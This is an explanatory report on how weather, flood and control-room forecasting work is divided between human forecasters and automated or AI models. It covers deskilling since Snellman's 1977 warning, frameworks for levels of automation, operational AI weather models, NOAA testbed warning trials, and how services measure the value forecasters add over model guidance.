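# Dividing forecasting work between people and models without losing human skill

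## What forecasters do and what automation has taken over

Operational forecasting is the routine prediction of a physical system, on a fixed timetable, for people who will act on the result. Weather services forecast the atmosphere, flood centres forecast river levels, and avalanche services forecast how stable the snow is. The operators of a power station or refinery also forecast all day, though they seldom call it that, by watching the plant and working out where its temperatures and pressures are heading. Computers now do much of this work, and in weather forecasting they do most of it. People check the output, correct some of it, decide on warnings and explain the forecast to its users. They also have to notice when a model fails and manage without it, which takes skills they may no longer use on an ordinary shift.

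### One forecast from start to finish

Weather forecasting begins with measurements. The German national weather service (Deutscher Wetterdienst, DWD) reported that its headquarters receives about eight terabytes of them every day (DWD, 2026). They come from 18 radars and more than 180 weather stations in Germany, as well as satellites, balloons, buoys and sensors on Lufthansa's airliners, according to *How scientists measure the atmosphere* (Berg, 2026). When the Covid-19 pandemic grounded much of that fleet, forecasts became slightly less accurate. Faulty readings also harm forecasts, and *Behind every forecast* (ECMWF, 2026) describes the monitoring that catches anomalies in the incoming data. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is an intergovernmental organisation whose global forecasts many national services use.

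Measurements don't cover most of the atmosphere, so a computer estimates the rest. It compares the latest short-range forecast of current conditions with new observations, then adjusts the forecast to fit them, allowing for the likely errors in both. Meteorologists call this step data assimilation and its result the analysis. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that the next model run starts from the analysis.

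The next step is to run the model. The established method is numerical weather prediction, which solves the physical equations of the atmosphere on a computer. The German service divides the globe into small triangles, and its supercomputer calculates step by step how temperature, pressure, humidity and wind change in them. Henning Weber, the service's head of information technology and operations, told Berg that an ordinary computer could run the same model, but tomorrow's forecast might then take two weeks. An AI weather model uses patterns learned from past weather data instead of these equations. It predicts the next state of the atmosphere, often six hours ahead, and then starts the next step from its own prediction. Services usually run either kind of model many times with slight variations to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. If 30 of 50 runs show a gale in the valley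 on Wednesday, the forecaster's first estimate of the chance is about 60%.

Model output for one town is often wrong in the same way again and again, because the model's terrain is smoother than the real valley. Statistical correction removes part of this error. In the classic method, Model Output Statistics (MOS), which Glahn and Lowry described in 1972, a statistician pairs past model output with what a local station then measured, and fits an equation such as

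$$\hat{T} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

Here $\hat{T}$ is the corrected temperature, the $x$ values are quantities from the model run (temperature, humidity, wind and so on), and the $b$ values are the weights that best fit past data. If the model has forecast temperatures two degrees too high in the valley on clear nights, the equation subtracts two degrees. It cannot correct an error that did not occur in the years used to fit the weights.

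Guidance is the automated forecast that a human forecaster receives before issuing anything. The forecaster compares several models, checks them against the latest radar and station reports, and may decide, for example, that a gale will arrive three hours earlier than the guidance predicts. The official forecast is whatever the service then issues, whether or not a person has changed the guidance.

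Warnings need further judgement because false alarms and missed gales both do harm. Berg writes that meteorologists at the German service check the models and decide when to warn. The last step is advising people who use the forecasts. A mayor's decision about whether to close a bridge depends on more than the wind speed, and pilots need a briefing before every take-off. When the US National Weather Service introduced a new regional model in November 2026, its director said it would improve forecasts, warnings and "decision support for local emergency managers", according to CIRES's *NOAA weather forecasting hits key milestone with Rapid Refresh Forecast System debut* (2026).

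On a normal day, every step up to the guidance now runs automatically, although people design, maintain and monitor the systems. DWD counted about 400,000 routine model forecasts in 2025 and some 100 million automatically produced maps and graphics. Editing has become optional because a service can issue the guidance unchanged. Writing the text may also become optional. *The Met Office just taught AI to watch weather data* reports that the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, has been exploring AI that drafts the Shipping Forecast, its bulletin for sailors. People still handle most warnings and advice.

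What researchers call the degree of automation depends on both which stages of a task the machine handles and how much authority it has at each stage. A list of automated steps covers only the stages. Two services can have identical models but differ greatly in how much authority the machine has. In one, a person is "in the loop" and routinely shapes each forecast before it goes out, while in the other, a person is "over the loop", supervising the software that issues the forecasts and stepping in when necessary.

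### Accurate forecasts and skilled people

Weather services verify their forecasts by scoring their accuracy, or how close they came to what observers later recorded. Meteorologists also use "skill" to mean how much a forecast improves on a simple reference, such as the average weather for the date. In this report, "skill" means only a person's ability to do the task.

Official forecasts may become more accurate every year because model guidance improves, while the forecasters who issue them become worse at forecasting without it. Verification of the official forecasts would show only the improvement. The forecasters' decline is an example of deskilling, which means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work that would have exercised it.

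### The same chain in a river and a control room

Flood forecasting follows the same sequence. Rain gauges, river gauges and snow measurements feed a hydrological model, which calculates how much water the soil will hold, how much will run off and when the runoff will reach each town downstream. Software compares the calculated river level with the gauge readings and corrects the difference. A forecaster then decides whether a strange reading comes from a rising river or a gauge clogged with debris, and whether the model treats the soil as drier than it is. The official forecast gives the height and time of the crest, and is the basis for flood warnings and advice to dam operators. River forecasters rely on other people's guidance as well as their own, because the river level also depends on rain that hasn't fallen yet. They also have few large floods to learn from.

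In a nuclear or chemical control room the chain is shorter and much faster. Sensors report temperature, pressure and flow, and automatic controllers adjust valves and pumps to keep each value where the operators set it. Alarms sound when a value leaves its range, and in a dangerous state a separate protection system can shut the plant down by itself. Operators forecast alongside this automation. One who sees a pump slowing, for example, works out that a tank will run low in ten minutes and acts before the alarm. This takes situation awareness, a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Nobody publishes these predictions, so there is usually no official forecast to verify, and a decline in the operators' skill is harder to see than in a weather office.

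### Snellman's warning

In January 1977 Leonard Snellman, who headed the scientific services division of the US National Weather Service's Western Region, warned the American Meteorological Society that its profession was developing "meteorological cancer". The text of his talk, *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (Snellman, 1977), describes a forecaster who can come to work, accept the numerical and MOS guidance, "put this into words, and go home" without using any meteorological knowledge. Snellman said many forecasters were already doing this and turning into communicators, and he called it a cancer because their number was slowly growing.

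He attributed this to incentives, not laziness. Forecasters who departed from the guidance could usually expect criticism if they were wrong but seldom got praise if they were right, so copying it was the safe choice. He also reported that enthusiasm for the job was falling, and that the quality of some forecasts seemed to be falling with it.

He still supported automation. "Certainly using automation to our greatest advantage is the correct path to follow", he told his audience, adding that the "wise old forecasters" who dismissed numerical prediction in the 1950s had turned out to be wrong. He disagreed with managers who wanted to confine forecasters to the first few hours of the forecast and leave the guidance unchanged for the rest. He wanted forecasters to work with the computer as they made the forecast, running small local models, looking up similar past weather and checking the recent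 biases of the guidance.

Snellman's evidence of decline is thin, as he partly conceded. National surface charts, which forecasters drew using numerical guidance, stopped improving after 1969. He thought forecasters might be deferring more to the computer, but the guidance may equally have stopped improving. In Chicago, the share of correct forecasts slipped for six years and then rose for two. He wrote that his interpretation needed more information.

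The better evidence came from a scheme that his region began in December 1975. Every week headquarters ranked its forecast offices by how far their rain probabilities improved on the MOS guidance. It used a form of the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with rain counting as 1 and no rain as 0. Over the first winter the forecasters' score was 11.9% better than that of MOS, and their lead over the guidance, which had been shrinking for several years, widened again. The comparison had no control group, and the stations differed somewhat from year to year. But a weekly ranking cannot have taught anyone much meteorology in four months, so the forecasters had probably kept their ability and stopped applying it. On this reading, the cancer of 1977 was primarily a loss of effort. His figures could not show whether ability itself fades after years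 of such habits.

A companion test on airport forecasts shows that verification can miss what people add. Forecasters correctly predicted 28% of the occasions when cloud came below 1,000 feet, while MOS predicted 11%. But the two sets of forecasts got about the same result on the Weather Service's standard score.

### AI weather models in late 2026

The guidance that Snellman's forecasters copied came from physical equations and regression. By December 2026 several major services were also running AI weather models on a fixed schedule as part of their regular output.

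ECMWF has the widest range of AI forecast products. Its first operational AI model, which produces a single global forecast, started on 25 February 2025, and the centre released a new version that August to correct a fault in the precipitation forecasts, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). An ensemble of 51 forecasts followed on 1 July 2025, and ECMWF (2025) announced that the ensemble would run alongside the physics-based system. ECMWF (2026) reported that second versions of both AI models went live on 12 May 2026 and added ocean waves and snow cover. The ensemble now runs four times a day and forecasts 15 days ahead, according to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2* (2026).

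In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Weather Service's parent agency, put three global forecasting systems into operation on 17 December 2025. The first produces a single forecast, and *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an AI emulator of NOAA's physics-based global model. The second is an AI ensemble of 31 forecasts, and the third is a hybrid ensemble of 62 that pools AI and physics-based forecasts. In early results, the AI ensemble's forecasts were as accurate as physics-based ensemble forecasts made 18 to 24 hours later, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026).

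A large part of the appeal of AI forecasts is that they need little computing to run. According to NOAA figures that CBS News reported in *NOAA says its new AI-driven weather models improve forecast speed and accuracy*, a 16-day run of the single AI forecast takes about 40 minutes and 0.3% of the computing that the physics-based model needs. That comparison excludes the computing used for training. NOAA was still working on the hurricane forecasts and the AI ensemble, whose members were not varied enough.

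Germany's weather service has run its own model, AICON, since March 2026. China's National Meteorological Centre led the development of Fengqing, a global ensemble for short- and medium-range forecasts. According to 观点新媒体's *风清AI气象预报系统V1.0投入运行 全球有效预报时效达11天* (2026), Fengqing had passed its operational review and entered service by mid-October 2026, and its forecasts are useful up to 11 days ahead. *Operational inference of AI-based weather models at FMI* (Laine, 2026) describes the operational framework that the Finnish Meteorological Institute has built for running AI models.

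Other services are still testing their models. Norway's Bris, which forecasts the Nordic region hour by hour for five days, was running in real time but still "pre-operational" when Ingstad, Haugen and colleagues presented it in *Bris*. In Britain, the Met Office calls the daily runs of its FastNet model a "non-operational trial" in *Artificial Intelligence for Numerical Weather Prediction*. ECMWF's newest extensions are also experimental, including the forecasts up to six weeks ahead that *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) introduced on 4 December.

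No service in this group has switched off its physics-based models. Caution is one reason, and another is that the operational AI models generally start from an analysis that a physics-based system helped produce, and were trained on decades of such analyses. ECMWF's system for forecasting directly from observations is still a prototype.

These launches have not removed the forecaster. NOAA presented its AI output as faster and more accurate guidance for forecasters, the same role MOS had in 1977. The Met Office expects meteorologists to keep interpreting and combining the models, partly because AI models may struggle with rare or extreme events. Weber told Berg that human advice remains crucial in critical situations. These are the services' own statements of intent, but they show that the services are counting on people who can improve on the guidance, or forecast without it, in the worst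 weather.

### The design problem

For this week's forecasts, it may well be right to give each task to the forecaster or the model, whichever does it better today. If model guidance is as good as the forecaster on ordinary days, it can go out unedited, leaving the forecaster to concentrate on storms.

Snellman asked whether a forecaster who merely accepts guidance until a critical situation arises can perform well when it does, and compared them to an athlete who plays the big games without ever practising. He also read out a letter from J. S. Sawyer, a retired British pioneer of numerical prediction, who regretted that the daily map discussions had stopped and wondered whether younger forecasters were gaining the same insight into the atmosphere. Sawyer's worry is the more troubling because it concerns people who may never acquire the skill, rather than veterans who are out of practice.

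An analogy and an old colleague's letter don't show whether skill fades, or how fast. But the structure of the problem is clear enough, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in her classic 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Forecasters learn on ordinary days what a normal error looks like, and so how to recognise an abnormal one. Each ordinary day handed to the machine lowers the practice share, the fraction of cases that people work through themselves instead of accepting the machine's result. The forecasts don't get worse at first, and may even improve. The harm comes later, on the day the guidance fails, and it falls on a forecaster who may have had no say in the arrangement. A service that divides its work by present performance alone may therefore be eroding the human skill it plans to rely on when the guidance fails.

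## Ways to divide a forecast between people and models

Designers have had formal methods for dividing work between people and machines since 1951. The oldest method compares what each does better, an approach that can leave forecasters out of practice. Later methods describe the division more precisely, and some let it change during a storm.

### Fitts's list

The American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a 1951 report on air traffic control that compared people with the machines of the day in eleven statements. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many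 things at once. Designers came to use this list to divide work, breaking a job into functions and giving each one to people or machines, whichever were listed as better at it.

For a flood forecast, the method assigns the arithmetic to the model and unusual gauge readings to the forecaster, which is roughly how river forecasting centres divide the work. Some entries on the list are out of date, because computers now store far more than any forecaster remembers and AI weather models work by finding patterns, but a forecasting service could update them.

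Sidney Dekker and David Woods made a more serious objection in 2002. They argued that when a machine takes over one function, the rest of the job always changes. Designers usually assume that it stays the same. For example, *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device independently doing a function that a human formerly carried out. A forecaster who stops calculating flood crests must instead recognise when the model's crests are wrong, which takes knowledge of both the river and the model.

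The list also leaves out practice, which people need to develop the judgement listed as one of their strengths. Fitts's report was more careful than many of the designers who borrowed from it, and urged great caution in assuming that people can monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it breaks down.

### Sheridan and Verplank's levels

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replaced the choice between person and machine with a scale of ten levels. In the version that later researchers mostly use, the levels run roughly as follows:

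1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. The computer acts, then informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
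9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
10. The computer acts without involving the person at all.

For a forecasting service, the most important step is from level 5 to level 6, because it changes what happens when the forecaster does nothing. A flood warning waits for approval at level 5, but at level 6 it goes out unless the forecaster stops it. In-the-loop arrangements therefore sit at level 5 or below, and over-the-loop arrangements start at level 6. By levels 8 and 9, supervision is becoming nominal because the forecaster may not hear about a warning in time to stop it.

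The main objection is that one number cannot describe a system with a lot of authority in one part of a task and very little in another. AutoWARN, which helps forecasters at Germany's weather service issue warnings, is a good example. *The Operational Warning Decision Support System AutoWARN* (Reichert, Hess and colleagues, 2017) describes the system, which became operational in 2015. The software uses regression on past forecasts to combine several weather models into one product. Every five minutes, it combines radar tracking, other observations and model output into a second product. It uses both to propose warnings on a one-kilometre grid. A forecaster checks the proposals and can change them or draw a warning from scratch. The software then produces all the text and graphics, including displays for about 11,000 municipalities.

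AutoWARN is at about level 4 when it proposes a warning and close to level 10 when it turns the approved warning into bulletins, so an average of 7 would describe neither task. Forecasters who can redraw a warning once and have the software rewrite every bulletin also arguably have more control than if they had to type each one, although the single scale implies that more automation must mean less human control.

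### Four stages of a task

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed splitting a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting on the decision) and giving each stage its own level of automation. Under this scheme, AutoWARN has low automation in the decision stage and high automation in the other three.

Software that calculates a river crest has a higher degree of automation than software that only collects gauge readings, and software that also recommends a warning has a higher degree still. People generally perform better with a higher degree of automation while the machine works, but worse when it fails.

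Parasuraman and his co-authors also proposed a way to choose between designs. The designer first asks how each design would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and then considers the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. Loss of skill, which Fitts's list left out, is therefore one of the main criteria.

The usual objection to the four stages is that real work doesn't pass through them in order. A forecaster who sees a river jump by half a metre in ten minutes suspects debris and checks the next gauge upstream, so analysis leads back to gathering information. Software that filters out strange readings before anyone sees them nominally automates only the first stage, but it also removes readings that could have made the forecaster suspicious. In 2018 Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who had studied operators in nuclear control-room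 simulators, questioned whether designers should keep using such frameworks for complex work at all. That may go too far, because the stages clearly describe what a machine does, even if they are a weak basis for predicting what its operator will do.

### One river gauge under four arrangements

Imagine a small town where water enters the first houses when the river gauge reads 4.0 metres. At six in the evening, after a day of rain, the river is at 2.9 metres and rising. The soil in the hydrological model is too dry, so the model puts the river at only 2.7 metres and predicts a crest of 3.8 metres at five in the morning. The actual crest will be 4.2 metres. The table shows what people and the model would each do under four arrangements.

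| Stage | Manual | In the loop | Over the loop | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Forecaster reads and checks the gauges | Software collects readings; forecaster checks odd ones | Software collects readings and flags faults | Software |
| Analysing | Forecaster works out the crest | Model calculates it; forecaster corrects it | Model calculates it; forecaster can rerun it | Model |
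| Deciding | Forecaster | Forecaster | Software applies a rule; forecaster can override it | Software applies a rule |
| Acting | Forecaster writes and sends the warning | Software drafts it; forecaster approves it and calls the town | Software sends it; forecaster calls in serious cases | Software sends it |

The manual forecaster works without a model. They compare the reading with the next gauge upstream, estimate how much rain will run off the wet ground, and use the travel times of past floods to work out when the crest will arrive. By eight o'clock they have forecast a crest just above 4 metres and send a warning nine hours ahead. This exercises every skill of a flood forecaster, including those they would need if the computers went down. But it is slow, so one person can cover only a few gauges, and a tired person will make arithmetic mistakes.

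A forecaster working in the loop starts from the model's guidance, which predicts a crest of 3.8 metres. They notice that the river is already 20 centimetres above the model's level and suspect that the soil is wetter than the model assumes, so they make it wetter in the model and run it again. The new forecast crest is 4.2 metres, and the warning goes out at half past six. The forecaster has practised diagnosing a model, deciding whether to warn and explaining the danger to the town, but not building a forecast from scratch.

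This is the best result of the four, but it depends on the forecaster having time to look at each forecast. If there are 80 gauges and the model updates every hour, the forecaster has 45 seconds for each forecast. A forecaster who approves all 80 without reading them is still formally in the loop but has a practice share of zero.

When the forecaster works over the loop, the software publishes the 3.8-metre crest at six. It sends no warning because its rule requires at least an even chance of reaching 4.0 metres. The forecaster watches a map of all 80 gauges, which flags any gap of more than 30 centimetres between river and model. Tonight's gap is at first too small to be flagged, so the forecaster must spot it unprompted or wait for it to grow. If the flag appears at ten, the forecaster takes over, corrects the model and warns the town at half past ten. They spend most of the shift practising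 watching and setting priorities. If they take over four of the 80 gauges, their practice share is 5%, although each of those four gets far more than 45 seconds of attention.

In the fully automatic arrangement, nobody can step in. New readings slowly raise the calculated crest, and the software sends a warning at midnight, five hours before the crest. Engineers use their skills to maintain the system, and analysts use theirs to study why the warning was late, but no one practises forecasting a flood. Full automation can still be the right choice where a small stream may rise too fast for a forecaster to respond, or where there are no river forecasters. It would also do better on a night when a forecaster would have "corrected" a good forecast and caused a false alarm.

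### The Hazardous Weather Testbed trials

In practice, forecasters may want a different one of these arrangements for each storm. *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (Karstens, Correia and colleagues, 2018) describes trials from 2014 to 2017 in which researchers let them choose. The trials took place at the Hazardous Weather Testbed in Norman, Oklahoma, where NOAA tries out new warning tools with working forecasters. US warning software has since changed, but the trials remain an unusually detailed record of how forecasters divide work with a machine when they have the choice.

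Thirty forecasters from the US National Weather Service took part, six in each of the first two years and nine in each of the last two. Three of the 2017 group had taken part in earlier trials. On each of the first four days of a test week, they worked through one live event and one past event replayed as if it were live. From 2015, emergency managers used the forecasts to make simulated decisions, such as when to sound sirens, and television forecasters joined them in 2016. The software logged what the forecasters did.

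In place of the usual fixed warning area, forecasters produced an outline that moved with the storm, with a probability of severe weather along its path. ProbSevere, a statistical model that draws on satellite, radar and short-range forecast data, supplied a first guess about every two minutes. Forecasters could replace its outline, speed, direction, margins of uncertainty, probability trend or explanatory text. After watching them work in 2015, the researchers distinguished four levels of automation:

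- **Manual forecast:** the forecaster supplies everything.
- **Forecaster's outline:** the forecaster controls the storm's outline, and the software supplies at least one other element.
- **Automated outline:** the software draws and moves the outline, and the forecaster changes at least one other element.
- **Automated forecast:** the software supplies everything.

In 2015 forecasters made about 60% of their forecasts manually. In 2016 they used the automated outline for over 80%. In 2017 the split was slightly more even, but they still used the automated outline for most forecasts. These shares exclude storms that forecasters left entirely to the machine, so they understate how much of the forecasting was automated.

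Karstens and colleagues attributed the yearly changes mainly to the tools, so the jump in 2016 doesn't necessarily show growing trust. ProbSevere had changed little. In 2015 the software produced so many false tornado outlines that forecasters deleted them and started again, and they recommended drawing tornadoes by hand from then on. The 2016 software let forecasters reshape an automated outline but discarded the changes when they issued the forecast, so some of the outlines counted as automated that year were ones forecasters had tried to change. The year with the most automation was also the slowest, with each forecast taking about a minute longer than in other years. The researchers suspected that the delay came from confusing controls and two extra tasks, which they later removed or combined.

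The software did not allow free transfer between all four levels until 2017. The shares from 2015 and 2016 therefore partly reflect its limits, and the 2017 shares are the best guide to what forecasters preferred.

When forecasters shared a forecast with the machine, they mostly left it the repetitive job of following the storm and did the interpretation themselves. They rewrote the explanatory text and the probability trend more than 80% of the time, but changed speed and direction in 40–50% of cases and the outline in only 10–20%. They accepted ProbSevere's current probability about 5% of the time in 2016 and about 30% in 2017, after the researchers had added a proper forecast of how that probability would change.

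The people receiving the forecasts wanted that interpretation. All six emergency managers in the 2017 trials rated the text ten out of ten for importance, and they ranked the probability below the storm's arrival time. The sample is tiny, but the result supports the forecasters' decision to spend their time on the text.

The division of work stopped working well when the software lost track of a storm. The software followed storms by matching outlines in successive radar images, and an outline could vanish, merge with another or reappear as several new ones. Some of these changes occurred because the storm had really split or merged, while others were algorithm failures. In 2015 forecasters usually took over the outline themselves, which removed the error but brought back the workload that automation had reduced.

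In 2016 the researchers introduced a repair procedure. When tracking broke, the software put the forecaster's last version back on the map and hid any overlapping automatic outline. The forecaster could then let the old outline expire or transfer its contents to the new one. This worked well when there were few storms, but the repairs added substantial work when neighbouring storms kept merging and splitting. A better tracking algorithm seemed to reduce the false breaks in 2017, though the evidence was anecdotal.

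Across the trials, forecasters tended to leave minor storms to the machine and take full manual control of the most severe ones, changing the level of control as a storm grew or weakened. This was manageable because the worst storms are rare. An analysis that Karstens and colleagues cited found that in 93–97% of cases an office had at most four or five tornado warnings to handle at once, even at its peak, and one forecaster can manage that many by hand. In some high-impact events, however, forecasters who kept the automated outline got more done, and used the time they saved to write more forecasts or study the radar.

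Leaving ordinary storms to the model so that forecasters can work on the hardest ones is sensible on a busy afternoon. Over several years, however, forecasters would be handling the hardest storms with little practice on ordinary ones. A one-week trial could not detect this effect.

### Warning tools in 2025 and 2026

ProbSevere is now part of routine operations at NOAA, which develops the model with CIMSS, a research institute at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. CIMSS's *ProbSevere v3* dates the third version's operational start to August 2025. Tracking is still a weakness in squall lines, which are long bands of storms. CIMSS's *ProbSevere Quick Guide* (2025) warns that poor tracking there can distort the probability trends.

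The direct successor to the testbed software automates the whole storm forecast. *Creation and Use of Automated Storm-Based Probabilistic Hazard Information* (Calhoun, Satrio and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system calculates each storm's outline, motion and probability every two minutes and displays its path to forecasters at selected offices. Forecasters still decide whether to issue a warning. About three quarters of the complaints about severe-storm forecasts concerned motion, and one forecaster saw paths pointing in the opposite direction to the storms. The developers have added several layers of smoothing and filtering because forecasters no longer correct each path before it appears.

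Forecasters also described benefits. At one office, a rising tornado probability led forecasters to look more closely at a storm's rotation and then issue a tornado warning. Another forecaster said the paths let the office tell towns further along whether a warning would reach them, "instead of relying 90% on forecaster intuition". This probably serves the towns better, but it also gives forecasters less practice using their intuition.

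Calhoun and colleagues propose to go further with a "warning recommender". It would draft severe thunderstorm warnings above a probability threshold, probably 40–60% by default, which each forecaster could adjust with a slider. Forecasters could use the drafts as a baseline for lower-priority storms and concentrate on complex or dangerous ones, which would build the testbed forecasters' habit into the software. The recommender is a prototype inside Hazard Services, the Weather Service's program for issuing warnings. Fourteen offices were testing the program's fourth version in September 2025, and national installation was scheduled for April to June 2026.

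A weather service can save time by automating only the last stage of a warning, after a forecaster has decided to issue it. NOAA's *A new hazardous weather warning system proves its mettle* (2025) reports that forecasters in St. Louis used such a system to issue 20 tornado warnings and 30 severe storm warnings during a four-day outbreak in March 2025. A forecaster who tested the system in Pittsburgh said that, with practice, it cut the time between deciding on a warning and issuing it from 30 seconds to 10 seconds.

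The next version of ProbSevere may avoid the tracking problem by not tracking storms. According to CIMSS, version 4 uses images of weather data to calculate, for every point on a map, the probability of severe weather within 20 kilometres during the next 45 minutes. But in the trials, forecasters and the machine passed storm outlines back and forth, so without outlines a service would need another way to share control. Version 4's output also still needs checking. In May 2026 it gave a probability above 75% ahead of a line of storms in Oklahoma, where forecasters issued no warning and nobody reported severe weather, and CIMSS (2026) concluded that the forecasters had been right.

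Alan Gerard, who took part in the testbed research and later left NOAA, writes in *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings* (2026) that tools to improve warnings in the United States were "slow to be implemented or sat on the shelf". This is one insider's opinion, but it is consistent with a recommender still being a prototype in 2025, long after the 2017 trials.

Germany has also kept forecasters involved for longer than its technology required. When AutoWARN was new, *The automated generation of weather warning proposals* (Schröder, Reichert and Heizenreder, 2015) stressed that forecasters issued the official warnings manually. More than a decade later, forecasters still draw thunderstorm warnings by hand around the storms that the software detects. *Closing the gap between nowcasting and warning* (Hammelmann, Brune and colleagues, 2026) reports that the workload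 can get so heavy that the warnings become inconsistent, with some areas drawn in more detail than others.

They are therefore automating these warnings. The new system updates every five minutes, and without smoothing, its warning levels can flicker up and down before a storm and confuse the public. Early results suggest that smoothing reduces the flicker without making the location or timing of the warnings less accurate. Human forecasters had been providing some of this stability, but nobody had listed it as one of their functions, an omission Dekker and Woods would have predicted.

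A second German prototype produces warnings of gusts, frost and rain. *Automated Warnings* (Felsberg, Königer and colleagues, 2026) reports that it runs continuously and reliably, though still for research. It is meant to give warning information up to seven days ahead, and *First Results and Evaluation of Automated Wind Gust Warnings* (Felsberg, Königer and colleagues, 2025) argues that frequent updates over so long a period require automated processing. As with the forecaster with 80 gauges, people can't review that many forecasts individually. Both prototypes belong to a programme that is replacing the national warning system. *From concept to reality* (Feige and RainBoW Team, 2026) says the new system will enter service in stages, starting with warnings for the general public.

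Switzerland's weather service, MeteoSwiss, uses a more cautious design. Since the end of 2025, it has given forecasters automated proposals for large-area rain warnings once each morning. Beusch, Knirsch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Insights from operationalizing a rain warning proposal algorithm for forecasters at MeteoSwiss* that forecasters can accept, modify or reject each proposal. Even when they accept one, they must add text about things such as likely impacts and what people should do. This makes it harder to approve a warning without thinking, although a forecaster can still write about the impacts of rain without checking the rain forecast.

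### Fixed and adaptive allocation

AutoWARN's division of work is mostly fixed in all weather: the software proposes warnings, the forecaster decides on them, and the software writes the bulletins. A fixed division makes it clear who is responsible at any hour, and a weather service can train people for it. But the same division has to suit both quiet days and the most severe storms.

Adaptive allocation moves tasks between person and machine during the work. In the testbed, for example, one storm could switch from automatic to manual handling and back within an hour. A person or a system has to trigger each transfer.

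The simplest option is to let the forecaster decide when to shift work to or from the model. Some researchers call this adaptable automation, to distinguish it from systems that reassign the work themselves. It keeps the forecaster in charge and lets them respond to things that no designer thought of. But the forecaster has to notice that they should step in, often when they are busiest. The controls also have to work. The lost edits of 2016 show how easily poor software can undo a forecaster's decision to take over.

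Software can also trigger the transfer. It might hand over a gauge when the model no longer matches the river, or take routine tasks away from an operator who is making more mistakes than usual. Experimental systems have also used signs of mental workload such as heart rate and brain activity. The forecaster doesn't have to notice the problem first, but may receive a difficult case without warning or any idea what has already happened. Broken tracking in the testbed amounted to an accidental transfer of this kind. The 2016 repair procedure made it manageable by preserving the forecaster's last version and offering a few clear choices, an approach that would also work well for planned transfers.

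As a compromise, software can raise the alert and leave the choice to the forecaster. In the testbed's spring 2023 trials, a notification system flagged storms whose probabilities were rising quickly and forecasts that nobody had updated recently. Long gaps between updates matter when warnings move with the storm; *Emergency Manager Preferences for Rapidly Updating Severe Weather Warnings* (2025) lists the time between forecaster interventions as one source of instability in such warnings.

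Services can also set a rule for when a forecaster takes over. A flood centre might require it whenever the guidance puts the crest above 4.0 metres. But in the small-town example, the model wrongly puts the crest at 3.8 metres, so the rule doesn't apply. A rule that depends only on the model's forecast will fail when that forecast is too low, which is when people need it. The rule should also use other information, such as an upstream gauge, a second model or the current difference between the modelled and observed river levels.

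The testbed forecasters mostly decided when to intervene based on a storm's severity. Severity shows where an error would do the most harm, which may not be where a forecaster improves the forecast the most. They might add more to a moderate storm that the software has misplaced than to a violent one that it has already identified correctly. Karstens and colleagues recorded who controlled each forecast, but their paper does not compare accuracy across the four levels. A service would have to score the same forecasts with and without the forecaster's changes to learn where intervening helps most.

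## Measuring where people improve on the model

To measure the effect of forecasters' changes, a weather service has to save and score both the model guidance and the official forecast. The difference between the scores shows how much the changes improved or worsened the forecast. Some services publish such comparisons. The US Weather Prediction Center, for example, lists its forecasters' average temperature error for days four to seven next to that of the National Blend of Models, an automated combination of many models' output.

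### Making the comparison fair

The analyst has to compare the model's guidance and the official forecast on the same cases. If Tuesday's guidance is missing, the analyst must also drop Tuesday's official forecast. Otherwise, the guidance may score better only because a hard day was left out of its score.

The guidance must also have been available when the forecaster made the forecast. The US National Hurricane Center releases its 12:00 UTC forecast at 15:00, but the 12:00 run of the main American global model isn't ready until about 16:00. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the model's previous run, shifted so that the storm starts from its current position.

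A fair comparison also requires people and software to predict the same thing. For many years at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology they didn't, and the hourly wind forecast had no clear definition, according to *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* (Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024). The software predicted a middle value for the wind on the hour, while forecasters aimed closer to the strongest sustained wind during the hour, which was more useful for warnings and some fire-danger products. Either forecast would look wrong if scored against the other's target. The Bureau now issues both, and uses a simple regression to calculate the hour's peak from the wind on the hour. In a test on data from spring 2019, this regression predicted the peak better than the forecasters or the old software.

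The Bureau's forecasters also said they would trust the results more if the scores were based on weather station observations instead of gridded estimates, which had known faults and often covered different hours from the forecasts. The developers agreed, and left out stations that don't represent their surroundings, such as one on the edge of an exposed cliff.

Finally, someone has to choose which guidance to compare the forecasters with, and this choice can decide the result. In 2014, Novak, Bailey and colleagues, in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, examined two decades of American rainfall forecasts. Their main measure was the threat score for at least an inch (25 mm) of rain in a day:

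$$\text{threat score} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}}$$

A hit is a place where both the forecast and the observed rainfall reached an inch. For the first day ahead, the forecasters scored 20–40% higher than two American models. From 2008 to 2012 they also scored 5–15% higher than ECMWF's model. At its long-term rate of improvement, the American global model would have needed about 13 years to catch up with them.

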